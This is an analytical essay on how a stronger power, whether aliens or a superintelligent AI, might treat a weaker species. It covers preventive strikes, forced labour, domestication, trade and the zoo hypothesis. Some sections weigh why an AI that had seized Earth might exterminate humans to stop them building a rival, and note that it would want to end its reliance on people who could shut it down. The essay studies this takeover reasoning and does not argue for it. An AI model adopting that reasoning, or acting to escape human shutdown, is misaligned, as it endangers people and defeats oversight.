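A weaker species can't guarantee how its descendants will behave thousands of years from now, and no interstellar authority exists to punish them if they break its promises. Even aliens who could read every human mind would learn only what living humans intend. Humans might do better to give up capabilities than to make promises, for instance by letting the aliens dismantle human spacecraft. But humans would then depend on the aliens' promises, which are no easier to enforce.

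According to Korhonen, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed to President Eisenhower in 1954 that the United States provoke a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten it. The group reasoned that a war with any chance of happening would eventually happen, and that a later one would be worse. But war is certain to happen eventually only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink towards zero too quickly.

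The United States never launched such a war. Korhonen attributes this to moral and political objections and to doubts that it would work. American forces were inadequate in the late 1940s, and once the Soviet Union had the bomb, some of its warheads would have got through in retaliation. The case shows that a stronger party can resist the argument for prevention, but it may be a poor guide to contact between species. Korhonen acknowledges that inhibitions against killing another species would probably be weaker, and fallout would not travel between stars.

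### When a strike pays

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Let $p$ be the chance that the weaker party becomes a threat, and $L$ the loss it would then cause. Let $C$ be the cost of the strike, $q$ the chance that somebody sees it, and $R$ the damage from retaliation. A stronger party that cares only about its own losses strikes if

$$pL>C+qR .$$

The numbers in the following table are invented. The stronger party would lose 1,000,000 units to a successful rival and 50,000 units to retaliation.

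| Case | Expected loss from sparing, $pL$ | Cost of strike, $C$ | Expected retaliation, $qR$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate gap: $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $q$ is 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 50 | Strike |
| Wide gap: $p$ is 1 in 100,000 and $q$ is 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 50 | Spare |
| Wide gap and a strike that is hard to see: $p$ and $q$ are both 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | Strike |

The size of the capability gap doesn't by itself determine whether the stronger party attacks. A wider gap makes a strike easier, but it also makes the weaker party less of a threat. If the threat has shrunk but the risk of retaliation hasn't, the stronger party spares the weaker. If the stronger party is advanced enough to hide the strike as well, it again has reason to kill.

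Striking a weaker species that could never become a threat would be a waste, even if the strike took few resources. Korhonen thinks a civilisation that had mastered interstellar travel would see a species confined to its planet this way. Korhonen considers the most likely attacker to be a less advanced civilisation that can send weapons to another star but still lives only around its own. It has more to fear, because a single attack could destroy it.

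The inequality overstates the benefit of striking because it assumes that a strike removes the whole threat. If survivors have a chance $p'$ of becoming dangerous, the strike prevents an expected loss of only $(p-p')L$. Survivors with a reason for revenge might even be more dangerous than the original population.

### Protecting third civilisations

A stronger party might destroy a future rival to protect others, even if it does not fear for itself. In the paper by Baum and colleagues, aliens who value civilisations might attack humanity because they expect it to do to civilisations across the galaxy what it has done to other species on Earth. If they doubted that humanity could change, they would have reason to act early, since a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it spreads.

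In this variant, a wide gap between the aliens and humanity is much less reassuring. Even if the aliens are invulnerable, the civilisations they want to protect may be as weak as humanity, or weaker. The loss $L$ now includes any harm that humans might do to those civilisations.

The idea is older than the 2011 paper. According to *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018), the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman used it in a reply to Tipler, who had argued in 1981 that extraterrestrial life doesn't exist. They suggested that any intelligent species would see the danger of uncontrolled growth, restrain itself, and try to destroy any life that didn't restrain itself.

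Aliens who valued civilisations would lose something by destroying one, so they would presumably try a warning or a blockade first. Baum and colleagues still advise caution in messages to space. They suggest leaving out evidence of rapid expansion and environmental damage, but not denying the damage, because the aliens may already have noticed it and would know the denial was false.

### Humans as makers of a rival AI

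A superintelligent AI that had taken control of the Earth might have little to fear from human weapons. Its main reason to fear humans would be that they had already built one superintelligence and could build another. The second could be roughly as capable as the first, so humans could be dangerous to the AI even if they were far weaker than it. This motive would remain after the AI had won, unlike any military reason it had for killing people during the takeover.

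The commitment problem could also cause a war among humans before any such AI exists. The LessWrong essay argues that a state might attack a rival that was about to develop superintelligence, because the rival could not credibly promise not to use its new power. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) applies the dark forest argument to AI built by aliens and expects any advanced civilisation that humans meet to be an artificial general intelligence.

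The threat that a second AI would pose to a ruling AI depends partly on when the second one appears. Early on, the two might be evenly matched. Later, the ruling AI could have a trillion times as much computing power. It isn't clear that this lead would protect it as well as numbers would protect an army of a billion soldiers from a hundred attackers, since the smaller system might find a weakness that the larger one had missed.

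A superintelligence could stop people from building a rival without killing everyone. Tegmark's gatekeeper, for example, blocks the construction of another superintelligence and otherwise leaves people alone. An AI with advanced robotics could watch every person with small drones and build controls into every computer, using a tiny share of the solar system's resources.

The reply is that containment could fail at any time, a risk that extermination would end. If humans had a hypothetical one-in-a-billion chance each year of evading the controls and building a rival, the chance that they would succeed at least once in the roughly five billion years before the Sun dies would be more than 99%. But the yearly risk would probably fall as the AI improved its safeguards, and a late rival would start far behind, so containment could be almost as safe as killing humans. An AI that placed no value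 on humans would still have no reason to accept the small extra risk, unless they were useful to it or killing them was also risky.

### Witnesses, distance and Earth's long survival

The strongest practical argument against striking is that it may reveal the attacker. In Korhonen's analysis, an attacker escapes punishment only if it has identified its targets, hits them, destroys them and provokes no response from any other civilisation. Its chance of escaping is the product of these four probabilities, so if each is 95%, it has about an 81% chance of escaping and a 19% chance of being punished. A more powerful civilisation could also send a distress signal as a trap to expose aggressors.

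The 95% figure is an assumption, and a far more advanced attacker might do better. At 99.9% each, the chance of punishment falls to 0.4%. Witnesses might also hide instead of avenging strangers. Dam constructs a case in which being noticed helps the striker. The exposure attracts a weak attacker, and a much stronger one then looks for a target elsewhere because it expects that the striker may already be dead.

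Distance is another obstacle. Baum and colleagues point out that two civilisations 50 light years apart would need a century to exchange a message and a reply, which might make a war too hard to coordinate. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) simulates civilisations that fight when they try to colonise the same planet, and finds that small ones can survive alongside dominant ones. But a preventive strike requires much less coordination than a war of conquest, and a civilisation could have reason to launch one even if it didn't want the planet.

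An attack from far away could also arrive with little warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel so close to the speed of light that it arrives 0.15 seconds after its signals. Slower weapons would also leave little time to respond. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect a probe moving at 12% of the speed of light only 12 to 24 hours before it hit.

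The delay is a problem for the attacker as well. If it fires a weapon at a tenth of the speed of light from 50 light years away, it sees its target as it was 50 years ago, and the weapon takes another 500 years to arrive. By then the target may have spread to other planets. This makes a late strike less likely to succeed, but also gives a fearful civilisation a reason to strike sooner. An AI on Earth would not face this delay, and there might be no witnesses able to punish it.

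Earth's history seems to count against the dark forest hypothesis. Atmospheric oxygen has revealed life here for hundreds of millions of years, yet nobody has sterilised the planet. Korhonen argues that hostile civilisations a billion years old would have had time to place automated sentinels around most stars, and that waiting for their victims to develop technology would have been a serious mistake.

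One reply is that oxygen is a sign of life, not of a rival, and most living planets may never produce one. Radio signals are a sign of technology, but humans have been leaking them into space for only about a century. An attacker could have detected them and struck by now only if it lived within about 50 light years, even if its weapons travelled at nearly the speed of light. Baum and colleagues add that changes in the atmosphere may only now be making humanity's expansion visible from afar.

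This reply works better for attackers whose strikes take a lot of resources than for those who could sterilise every living planet with little effort. Earth's survival is evidence against the existence of the second kind, but weaker evidence than it first appears, because no humans would exist to notice if aliens had sterilised the Earth long ago.

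## Enslavement, domestication and trade

A weaker species might survive because it is useful. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in which Samuel Butler, under the pseudonym Cellarius, predicted that machines would succeed humans as rulers of the Earth. Butler argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals, but much faster, so humans would one day become the inferior race.

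Butler expected humanity to survive this. Humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off than in their wild state. He reasoned that the machines would treat people well because the machines would depend on them. Machines could not eat humans as humans eat sheep, but they would need humans to fuel them, repair them and build new machines. If humanity died out, the machines would be as badly off as the British would be if every animal in Great Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped.

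Butler added that this would hold only until machines could reproduce without help, and that people had every reason to give them that ability. The letter ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He was at least half joking, but the weakness he identified in his own argument is serious, because usefulness protects a species only until the stronger party finds a substitute.

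### When force pays

Being useful doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Economists have studied when forcing people to work is more profitable than hiring them, and one of the best-known answers came from Russian history.

Russian peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a century later. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, connects the change to a shortage of labour. The government needed large armies and paid its soldiers with land. But land was plentiful, and became more so as Russia conquered the Volga region. Peasants who could farm for themselves would not work for less than their own farms would yield, and a landowner who paid them that much had nothing left over. The soldiers could live off their estates only if the law stopped the peasants from leaving.

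Domar's general claim is that a farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. Herman Nieboer had argued much the same in 1900, after comparing many societies, so the idea is often called the Nieboer-Domar hypothesis. Domar thought Nieboer had claimed too much, because free land doesn't produce serfdom unless a government helps the landowners. In the American North, it mostly produced family farms.

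The hypothesis also suggests how slavery ends. Let $P_f$ and $P_s$ be the output of a free worker and a slave, $W_f$ the free worker's wage and $W_s$ the cost of keeping the slave. An owner who cares only about profit frees his slaves if

$$P_f-P_s>W_f-W_s .$$

As a population grows and land runs short, the free wage falls towards bare subsistence. Owning people then saves almost nothing compared with hiring them, and in Domar's words the slaves "become free provided they stay poor".

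The Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, yet serfdom didn't return to England, and Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little help in explaining why. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer buys an amount of coercion $g$, which could mean guards, friendly courts or guns. A worker who refuses the job gets $\bar u-g$, where $\bar u$ is what she could get elsewhere if nobody threatened her. If she accepts, she chooses her effort $a$, which is also the probability that the work succeeds. The employer can reward success and punish failure.

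Coercion saves the employer money because a worker with a worse alternative will accept a lower wage. Suppose that the employer keeps effort the same, still pays some wage for success, and can threaten a harsher punishment for failure at no cost. Each extra unit of $g$ then cuts the wage for success by one unit. The employer pays that wage with probability $a$, so the average saving is $a$. The employer buys coercion until the cost of one more unit equals the saving:

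$$\eta\,\chi'(g)=a .$$

Here $\chi(g)$ is a cost that rises ever more steeply with $g$, and $\eta$ reflects how difficult the law and technology make coercion. The equation expresses the paper's main result, that effort and coercion rise and fall together. An employer who gains more from effort will demand more of it and use more force. A coerced worker is therefore worse off with a more productive employer, whereas standard models of free labour predict the opposite. A worker with better alternatives is more expensive to motivate, so the employer demands less effort and uses less coercion.

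Labour scarcity encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, but discourages it by improving workers' alternatives, such as work in towns. In the model, coercion increases only if scarcity raises the price by more than it raises the value of the alternatives. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) recounts that the plague killed a comparable share of people in eastern and western Europe. The model could explain why serfdom then intensified in the east and declined in the west. Klein and Ogilvie tested the theory in *Was Domar Right?* using data from 1757 on 11,349 Bohemian serf villages. They found that more land per worker meant more coercion on balance, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful.

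The model implies that a superior intelligence that wanted a weaker species' labour would have reason to take it by force. Humans confined to one planet would have almost nowhere else to go, and their employer might be extremely productive. Both conditions favour force, as they did when Europeans brought slaves to Caribbean islands whose own populations had collapsed. If machines could do the same work for next to nothing, the stronger party would have no reason to enslave anyone. Domar's peasants gained their freedom when labour became cheap because their work was still worth enough to feed them, but a species whose work was worth less than its food could not live on its wages.

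### Control of breeding

Enslavers have to keep restraining captives who want to leave, but domestication can remove that wish. A stronger party that controls a species' breeding can favour the docile and productive animals, and after many generations their descendants may want roughly what their owner wants. Dogs, unlike wolves, come when called and don't have to be caged.

Measured by numbers, domestication has been very successful for some species. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) estimates that the world's livestock weighed about 630 million tonnes and humans about 390 million, while wild land mammals weighed about 22 million and marine mammals about 40 million. Domestic dogs weighed nearly as much as all wild land mammals.

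There are hundreds of millions of dogs and probably fewer than 300,000 grey wolves. Cattle number about 1.5 billion, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. The last known one died in Poland in 1627. The usefulness of cattle did not protect the aurochs and may have harmed it, since cattle grazed the same pastures. A stronger party that found humans useful might preserve a version it had bred and let the original die out.

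A lineage can thrive even if its animals live miserably. Butler claimed that eating meat had added far more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away, because people give their livestock whatever suits them best. That is harder to believe of modern broiler chickens than it was of sheep on a New Zealand hillside. People have bred broilers to grow so fast that most go to slaughter at around six weeks old. Their numbers depend on the demand for meat, and a farmer who cares only about profit will look after their welfare only as far as it affects the yield. Many people do care about animals for their own sake, but that protection doesn't come from the animals' usefulness.

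Beekeeping shows how control can resemble exchange. A beekeeper provides a hive and some protection, and takes honey. But the bees have no say over how much they get in return. The beekeeper also chooses the queens, calms the colony with smoke, moves it by truck and often replaces its winter stores with cheap syrup.

### Why humans don't trade with ants

Some people doubt that a superintelligence would bargain with humans, because humans don't trade with ants. They think stronger parties just take what they want. The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks this argument misunderstands both trade and ants. An ant colony owns almost nothing worth stealing, but it could do a lot of work that nobody can extract by force. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue to cracks inside walls, watch buildings for smoke, chase other insects off crops, or agree to stay out of kitchens.

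She estimates that a million ants would work for \$5 a day. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million need 2 kilograms of food, or about \$3 worth of sugar, and the rest is to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that about 50 grams of crumbs fall on the floor of a small cafeteria each day. The ants could sweep it for \$5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States costs around \$35 an hour. These are rough guesses, but the difference is large enough that both sides could gain from a trade.

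Grace concludes that humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Nobody can tell ants what the job is or that they will get something in return, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. Humans and an AI that speaks human languages wouldn't have this problem. Even if humans couldn't understand most of the AI's thoughts, they could understand a simple offer such as "leave this place and you won't be harmed".

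Her argument shows that a capability gap need not make the weaker side useless. But flexibility may matter more than communication. Ants lack both the language to be told about an unfamiliar task and the flexibility to carry it out, and a shared vocabulary wouldn't help much with the second problem. Compared with a superintelligence, humans might have a similar deficiency that they cannot even describe.

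The way people treat animals that do understand them is more worrying. Dogs and horses follow commands and respond to rewards, yet humans mostly own them. A dog that appears in films may earn its trainer a fortune and receive only treats. Slave owners could talk with their slaves but still didn't bargain with them as equals. Communication makes threats possible as well as offers, and if ants could understand both, many householders might prefer to threaten them.

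A lack of trust could also discourage trade. Hiring an ant colony could be a mistake even at \$5 a day if one ant in a hundred took offence and chewed through electrical cables. Some humans would probably sabotage an AI that had taken over their planet, however generous its terms.

The strongest objection is that humans could replace the ants. If humans could speak to ants, they might also learn to breed ants that ate and asked for less, or build tiny robots that needed no sugar. Ants have an advantage inside pipes and walls because human engineers can't yet match them at that scale. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans can at some point, and wonders whether AI systems might trade with ants for longer than with people. She expects that humans could remain useful in various niches for a while, even after AI becomes very powerful.

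### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Economics seems to offer an answer to the objection about replacements. As Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* explains, David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The gains depend on what each party has to give up to make a thing.

Suppose a machine can make 50 chips or 25 baskets in an hour, and a human can make 1 chip or 2 baskets. The machine is far better at both, but it gives up 2 chips for each basket it makes, while the human gives up only half a chip. Both therefore gain from trading at any rate between half a chip and 2 chips per basket. At 1.5 chips per basket, a human who works ten hours can trade 20 baskets for 30 chips, instead of making only 10 chips in that time. The machine would need 48 minutes to make those baskets, long enough to make 40 chips, so it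 gains 10 chips by trading.

The human also needs land and energy to live. Suppose the amount that keeps one person alive for a day could instead run the machine for 30 minutes, in which it would make 25 chips. The human earns 30 chips and can trade 25 of them for the land and energy, so the arrangement lasts. Now suppose the machine becomes twice as fast at both tasks.

| | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
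|---|---|---|
| Machine time saved by the human's 20 baskets | 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Most the machine would pay for the baskets | 40 chips | 40 chips |
| Machine time that the human's land and energy would allow | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Chips the machine could make in that time | 25 | 50 |
| Does the human's work cover the upkeep? | Yes | No |

The human is as productive as before and still has a comparative advantage in baskets, because the machine gives up 2 chips to make one and the human gives up only half a chip. But the resources that keep the human alive have become more valuable in another use, and the human's work can't pay for them at any price the machine would accept. Comparative advantage "alone doesn't mean you get to eat", as *On comparative advantage and AGI* puts it.

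Humans who own their land don't have to buy it, so they could go on selling baskets at a profit for ever, as long as the stronger party respects their property. Ricardo's argument compares trading only with leaving each other alone, but a stronger party may also be able to take the land. Yudkowsky, whom *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes at length, gives the example of European settlers in America, who could profit more from the inhabitants' land than from their labour. A follow-up comment on that piece adds that those who can force people to work don't have to pay them.

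So trade protects the weaker side in two situations. Either its work is worth more than the resources it lives on, or something stops the stronger side from taking those resources.

### The decline of the horse

Horses lost both protections. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark reports that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below 2 million by 1924. He notes that there was always a wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Horses and mules in the United States numbered more than 21 million in 1900 and about 3 million in 1960, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015).

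Steam power had been spreading for a century before 1901, and for most of that time it increased demand for horses, because they hauled goods and passengers to and from the railway stations. Demand collapsed when engines became small and cheap enough to do that work too. Rising demand for human labour in the early years of advanced AI would therefore be weak evidence of what would happen later.

Tabarrok (2025) responds to the comparison between humans and horses in *What About The Horses?*, defending his view that artificial general intelligence would not make human labour worthless. The discussion of *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* lists three ways in which humans differ from horses. Engines replaced nearly everything a working horse did, whereas AI may be a less complete substitute for people. Humans can use new technology to become more productive, but horses could not. Humans also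 own the AI systems and will spend some of the proceeds on things other humans make.

Ownership is the most important of these differences. It would keep people fed if they remained in charge, but not if the AI were stronger and had stopped recognising human property. The ability to use better tools would help people until the tools worked as well without them. How long AI will remain an incomplete substitute for people is uncertain, but a superior intelligence with good robots would presumably try to make the substitution complete.

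Horses didn't die out. People in rich countries still keep millions of them, mostly for sport and companionship, which no car has replaced.

### What humans might still supply

Baum and colleagues doubt that an advanced civilisation would want slaves. Drawing on Sagan and his fellow astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, they argue that a society able to cross interstellar space has probably solved its labour and food problems through machines, artificial synthesis and conservation.

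This seems right for mature civilisations, but an AI at an early stage might be less self-sufficient. If it seized power before robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories, it would need people to keep it running, much as Butler's machines did. It would have good reason to end that dependence quickly, since those people could shut it down.

After that period, humans would have to supply something that machines couldn't provide more cheaply. Baum and colleagues mention that aliens might want converts to their beliefs. Converts might be hard to replace if the aliens wanted to persuade minds that had developed independently of them. Aliens are less likely to need humans as customers, because humans would first have to earn the money to buy their products.

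A weaker species might also be useful as a source of information. If it had evolved independently, scientists could learn a lot from it about which features of minds are common and which are accidents. But much of this knowledge could be copied, and a civilisation that had scanned enough brains and libraries might lose interest in the living species.

Human trade with a superior intelligence would be safest in products that have to come from a human. People still pay to watch sprinters although cars are faster, and they value an original painting above a perfect copy. If a superior intelligence had similar tastes, machines could not undercut humans in these products, because human origin would be part of what it wanted. But it would need only enough humans to meet its demand, and it might prefer to breed them for the purpose.

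## Conservation, and being left alone

A stronger party may protect or ignore a weaker species that does no work for it. Its reasons for protecting the species matter. Baum and colleagues distinguish between people who protect an ecosystem for their own benefit and those who protect it for its own sake.

### Motives for protection

A superior intelligence might protect a weaker species because others who want the species spared pay it to. The other main motives are knowledge, enjoyment and respect for the way the species would develop on its own.

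A living world that arose independently contains information that nobody could recover after destroying it. Its history depended on countless accidents, so a simulation that started from the same chemistry would produce different animals and different languages, if it produced any languages at all. A scan of every brain and library would record only what a species had done so far. A civilisation that wanted to know what the species would do next would have to keep it alive, and probably stay at a distance.

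Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, thought a superior civilisation would have reason to keep its distance, because humanity would stop developing if that civilisation shared everything it knew. Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, agreed and added that he would rather do research than be a perpetual pupil. On this view, early contact would deprive humans of the pleasure of discovery and the aliens of any original ideas humans might have had.

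Curiosity is unreliable protection, though. A civilisation that had already studied a million living worlds would be less interested in another. Curious aliens might also learn more by experimenting than by watching. The radio astronomer John Ball called this possibility the laboratory hypothesis and thought it "morbid and grotesque" (Felton, 2022, *The Laboratory Hypothesis*).

A superior intelligence might also keep a weaker species for enjoyment. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) notes that the word "zoo" suggests a public that finds humans amusing, as well as scientists who study them. A species kept for this reason, like the performing seals, would survive only as long as others continued to enjoy it.

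A stronger party that respected a species' own course would care that the species ran its own life, whether or not the result was interesting or pleasant to watch. Of these motives, only this one would make the stronger party keep away even if it could learn more or enjoy itself more by interfering. It could also make the stronger party a poor rescuer. Suppose a plague threatened to kill half of humanity. Aliens who enjoyed humans would probably cure it, and curious aliens might want to see what happened. Aliens who respected humanity's course would have to decide whether a cure was interference, and they might withhold it.

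### The zoo hypothesis

The best-known account of a protected humanity is Ball's *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), which suggests that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and that it has set humanity aside in a kind of zoo or wilderness area. Ball wanted to explain why nobody has contacted Earth, a puzzle usually called the Fermi paradox.

Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, considers an optimistic case in which one technological species arises in the Galaxy every year and lasts a thousand years. Only about a thousand would exist now, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light years away, so it isn't surprising that radio searches have found nothing. But about ten billion would have existed over the Galaxy's history, or roughly one for every ten stars, so it is much more surprising that none of them took over the Earth.

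Ball reasoned that most civilisations would be either primitive or far more advanced than humanity, because humanity's stage is so short. By analogy with human history, he expected advanced civilisations to eventually destroy, tame or absorb those that lagged behind, so only the most advanced would matter. These could easily reach Earth but haven't done so openly, so he concluded that they must be avoiding it on purpose. He pointed out that humans also set aside wilderness areas, and that in a perfect zoo the animals would not know about their keepers.

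The lack of evidence for other civilisations doesn't show that they are avoiding humans. Ball himself later listed ten possible answers to Fermi's question, including that no other civilisations exist and that other civilisations know about humans but don't care. He called the latter likely, but unpopular because people like to feel important.

The hypothesis doesn't specify when the quarantine would end. Baum and colleagues suggest that the aliens might be waiting for a milestone such as a programme of deliberate messages to space, travel at the speed of light, sustainable development or international unity. The milestone would presumably depend on why the aliens were hiding. Aliens who wanted to watch an undisturbed history would lose their reason to hide once humans had discovered them, whereas aliens who worried about what humans might do in space would care more about how humans behaved.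 In *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015), João Pedro de Magalhães proposed broadcasting an invitation to reply. An answer would settle the matter, but silence would prove very little, since aliens who had hidden for a million years might not reveal themselves just because humans asked.

### Whether many civilisations could keep one rule

A quarantine seems easy to maintain if only one civilisation can reach Earth, but if many can, a single message or spacecraft from any of them could reveal that aliens exist. Suppose 500 civilisations could reach Earth, and each independently had a 99% chance of never breaking the quarantine. The chance that all of them would comply is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If policing raised each civilisation's chance to 99.99%, the chance that all would comply would rise to about 95%. So the hypothesis depends much more on enforcement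 than on most aliens being well-meaning.

One way to get such uniformity is for the first civilisation to teach its rule to all the later ones. Hair, in a 2011 model, found that the first civilisation might have the Galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years, which seems long enough to establish a tradition. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, replied that distance matters as well as time. If civilisation $i$ arises at time $t_i$ and place $\mathbf r_i$, the test of whether it can influence the next one from the start is the sign of

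$$H_i=c^2(t_{i+1}-t_i)^2-|\mathbf r_{i+1}-\mathbf r_i|^2 ,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. If $H_i$ is negative, the next civilisation develops its own customs before any signal can reach it. For example, a civilisation that arises 10,000 years after another but 20,000 light years away will have had 10,000 years to form its own opinions about contact when the first message arrives.

Forgan simulated civilisations in the part of the Galaxy most suitable for life. When their times and places of origin were unrelated, $H_i$ kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain of shared culture broke repeatedly. In a more realistic model of the Galaxy's stars, where complex life was rare, the chain still broke at least once in each of the 30 runs. This test is strict, since an early civilisation that lived long enough could teach later ones its traditions directly, despite a break in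 the chain.

*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016) relaxed the test in a later model by counting groups instead of links. The earliest civilisation starts the first group, and every civilisation its signals reach in time joins. The earliest civilisation left out starts a second group, and so on. A single group would be a "Galactic Club" that could agree on one policy towards Earth, while several would be "Galactic Cliques" with different customs.

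The model usually produced cliques, and one very old civilisation was not enough to unite the Galaxy. With an average lifetime of 100,000 years and arrivals spread over about 100 million years, almost every civilisation was alone until there were more than 300 of them. Even when arrivals fell within about a million years of one another, the number of groups levelled off at around three. In the runs with 500 civilisations, a single club formed only when the average lifetime was above about 250,000 years. Forgan's conclusions are stricter, and require all civilisations to last much longer than a million years and arise quite close together in time for a single club to form.

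These results concern only the customs civilisations start out with. Cliques that met later could negotiate a common policy, or the strongest could impose one. Forgan thinks a galaxy-wide rule would most likely be imposed. Earth could also be left alone without a galaxy-wide rule, if it lies inside the territory of one clique that opposes contact and can keep everyone else out.

Keeping others out is also difficult, as the science fiction writer James Cambias argues in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024). The keepers have to tell other civilisations where the zoo is. If they warn visitors by shooting at them, they may start a war with someone who controls many star systems. They also have to hide both the warnings and themselves from the zoo's inhabitants, which is hard because a civilisation able to operate between stars would give off a lot of heat and radiation.

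Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?*, accept that the zoo hypothesis has serious problems but think the alternatives are worse. They conclude that technological civilisations are either extremely rare or hiding. In the passages quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), they point out that independent civilisations might have had to keep the same rules for billions of years. They consider two solutions. A single early civilisation might have imposed its rules on all the later ones, as the astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested. Or, as Amri Wandel has proposed, the aliens might care only about technological societies, so they would have needed to hide for only a few centuries or millennia.

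Wandel's proposal shortens the period of hiding, but it doesn't explain why no aliens settled on Earth before humans existed. That would require aliens either to have protected living planets all along or not to have wanted them.

Crawford has since become more sceptical of the zoo hypothesis. In his 2026 paper, he argues that it doesn't work if civilisations are common, because there is no reason to assume they would all obey the same rules. He therefore thinks civilisations are probably rare.

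He also proposes a way to look for civilisations that are trying to hide. Any species that mines asteroids or builds large structures in space will produce debris. Starlight would push the smallest specks out of their home system, and some would drift into ours, where even careful zookeepers might be unable to stop them. Grains of unusual alloys a thousandth of a millimetre across could still be lying in the Moon's soil. If scientists found many such grains but no living civilisation, the zoo hypothesis would look more plausible, although the makers might have died out. A Galaxy full of rich biospheres but apparently without technology could also mean that civilisations are hiding, or that technology rarely evolves. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch hope that exploration can show whether civilisations are hiding or rare within fifty years.

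At present, the silence from space is poor evidence that strong civilisations protect weak ones, because there may be no strong civilisations nearby.

### Survival without protection

A weaker species can also survive without protection, through avoidance or indifference. In avoidance, the two species could hurt each other or want some of the same things, but the stronger one loses less by keeping away than by fighting. In indifference, their needs don't overlap.

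People mostly avoid wasps. Someone who finds a nest in the woods walks around it, because destroying it would take effort and might get them stung. The same person will probably call an exterminator if the nest is in a child's bedroom, where the wasps are no more dangerous but are harder to avoid.

Greater capability can make a weaker party easier to avoid, as well as easier to destroy. Someone with a perfect insect repellent has less reason to destroy nests, and an AI that wanted more energy might find a new source instead of fighting humans for their power stations.

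This argument is right as far as it goes, but the costs differ in an important way. Suppose that avoiding a species costs $a$ each year and eliminating it costs $E$ once, including any damage from its resistance. A stronger party that cares only about cost, and cares equally about all years, prefers elimination if it expects to deal with the species for longer than

$$T=\frac{E}{a} .$$

If $E$ is 1,000 and $a$ is 1, elimination works out better after a thousand years. If better technology divides both by a hundred, $T$ stays the same. But part of $a$ is the value of the land and energy that the stronger party leaves to the weaker, and this may not fall at all. If $E$ drops to 10 while $a$ stays at 1, elimination works out better after ten years. Avoidance therefore ends when the stronger party expects to lose more by keeping away than by getting rid of the weaker, and if it is immortal, its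 losses from keeping away have longer to add up.

A stronger party stops leaving a weaker one alone when it finds a use for something the weaker one needs, even if the weaker one has done nothing to attract attention. For most of history, nobody had any reason to disturb the animals on the deep Pacific seabed. Some of them live on potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel and cobalt. Companies now want to mine those lumps, partly to make batteries, and the lumps take millions of years to grow back.

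Ball thought that this kind of safety might be greatest where the capability gap is widest. Biologists expect one species to drive out another when the two compete for the same resources, and he doubted that very advanced aliens would compete with humans for much. He compared an Earthlike planet to the empty eggshell a bird has left behind. But a civilisation that has outgrown planets may still want their matter.

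A stronger party might also stop growing before it reaches everyone. In *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, the small civilisation survived beside a dominant one because the dominant one's planets had run out of colonisation attempts or suitable neighbours. The paper treats this as support for the zoo hypothesis, but the dominant civilisation wasn't protecting the small one and could have reached it with better engines.

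### Peoples whom states have agreed not to contact

The closest human parallel to the zoo hypothesis is the policy of leaving isolated peoples alone. These are small groups, mostly in the Amazon, who avoid sustained contact with surrounding societies. Ball cited such policies as a precedent for his hypothesis.

For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials tried to contact isolated groups. They hung machetes and metal pots in the forest as gifts, and hoped to make peace with the groups before settlers arrived and shot them. Many groups had no immunity to influenza or measles, and contact was often a disaster. The Panará numbered several hundred before officials contacted them in 1973, when the government was building a road through their land, and two years later 79 were left.

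In 1987 the government's indigenous agency, FUNAI, reversed the policy under the influence of Sydney Possuelo and other field agents who had seen the results of their own expeditions. Since then, agents have looked for abandoned camps and gardens, mapped the area a group uses and tried to keep outsiders away. They make contact only if they think the group will otherwise die.

The policy restricts the state more than it restricts the isolated people, who can approach others if they want to. In 2014 a small group came out of the forest in the state of Acre after attacks by outsiders. They caught influenza, and a medical team treated them. In February 2025 a young man walked into a riverside settlement in the state of Amazonas, stayed for less than a day and went back. Their freedom to approach outsiders partly answers another of Cambias's objections to a galactic zoo, that the keepers deny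 the inhabitants any choice. Isolated peoples generally know that outsiders exist, and many hide because of past massacres, but humans have never had the chance to refuse contact with aliens.
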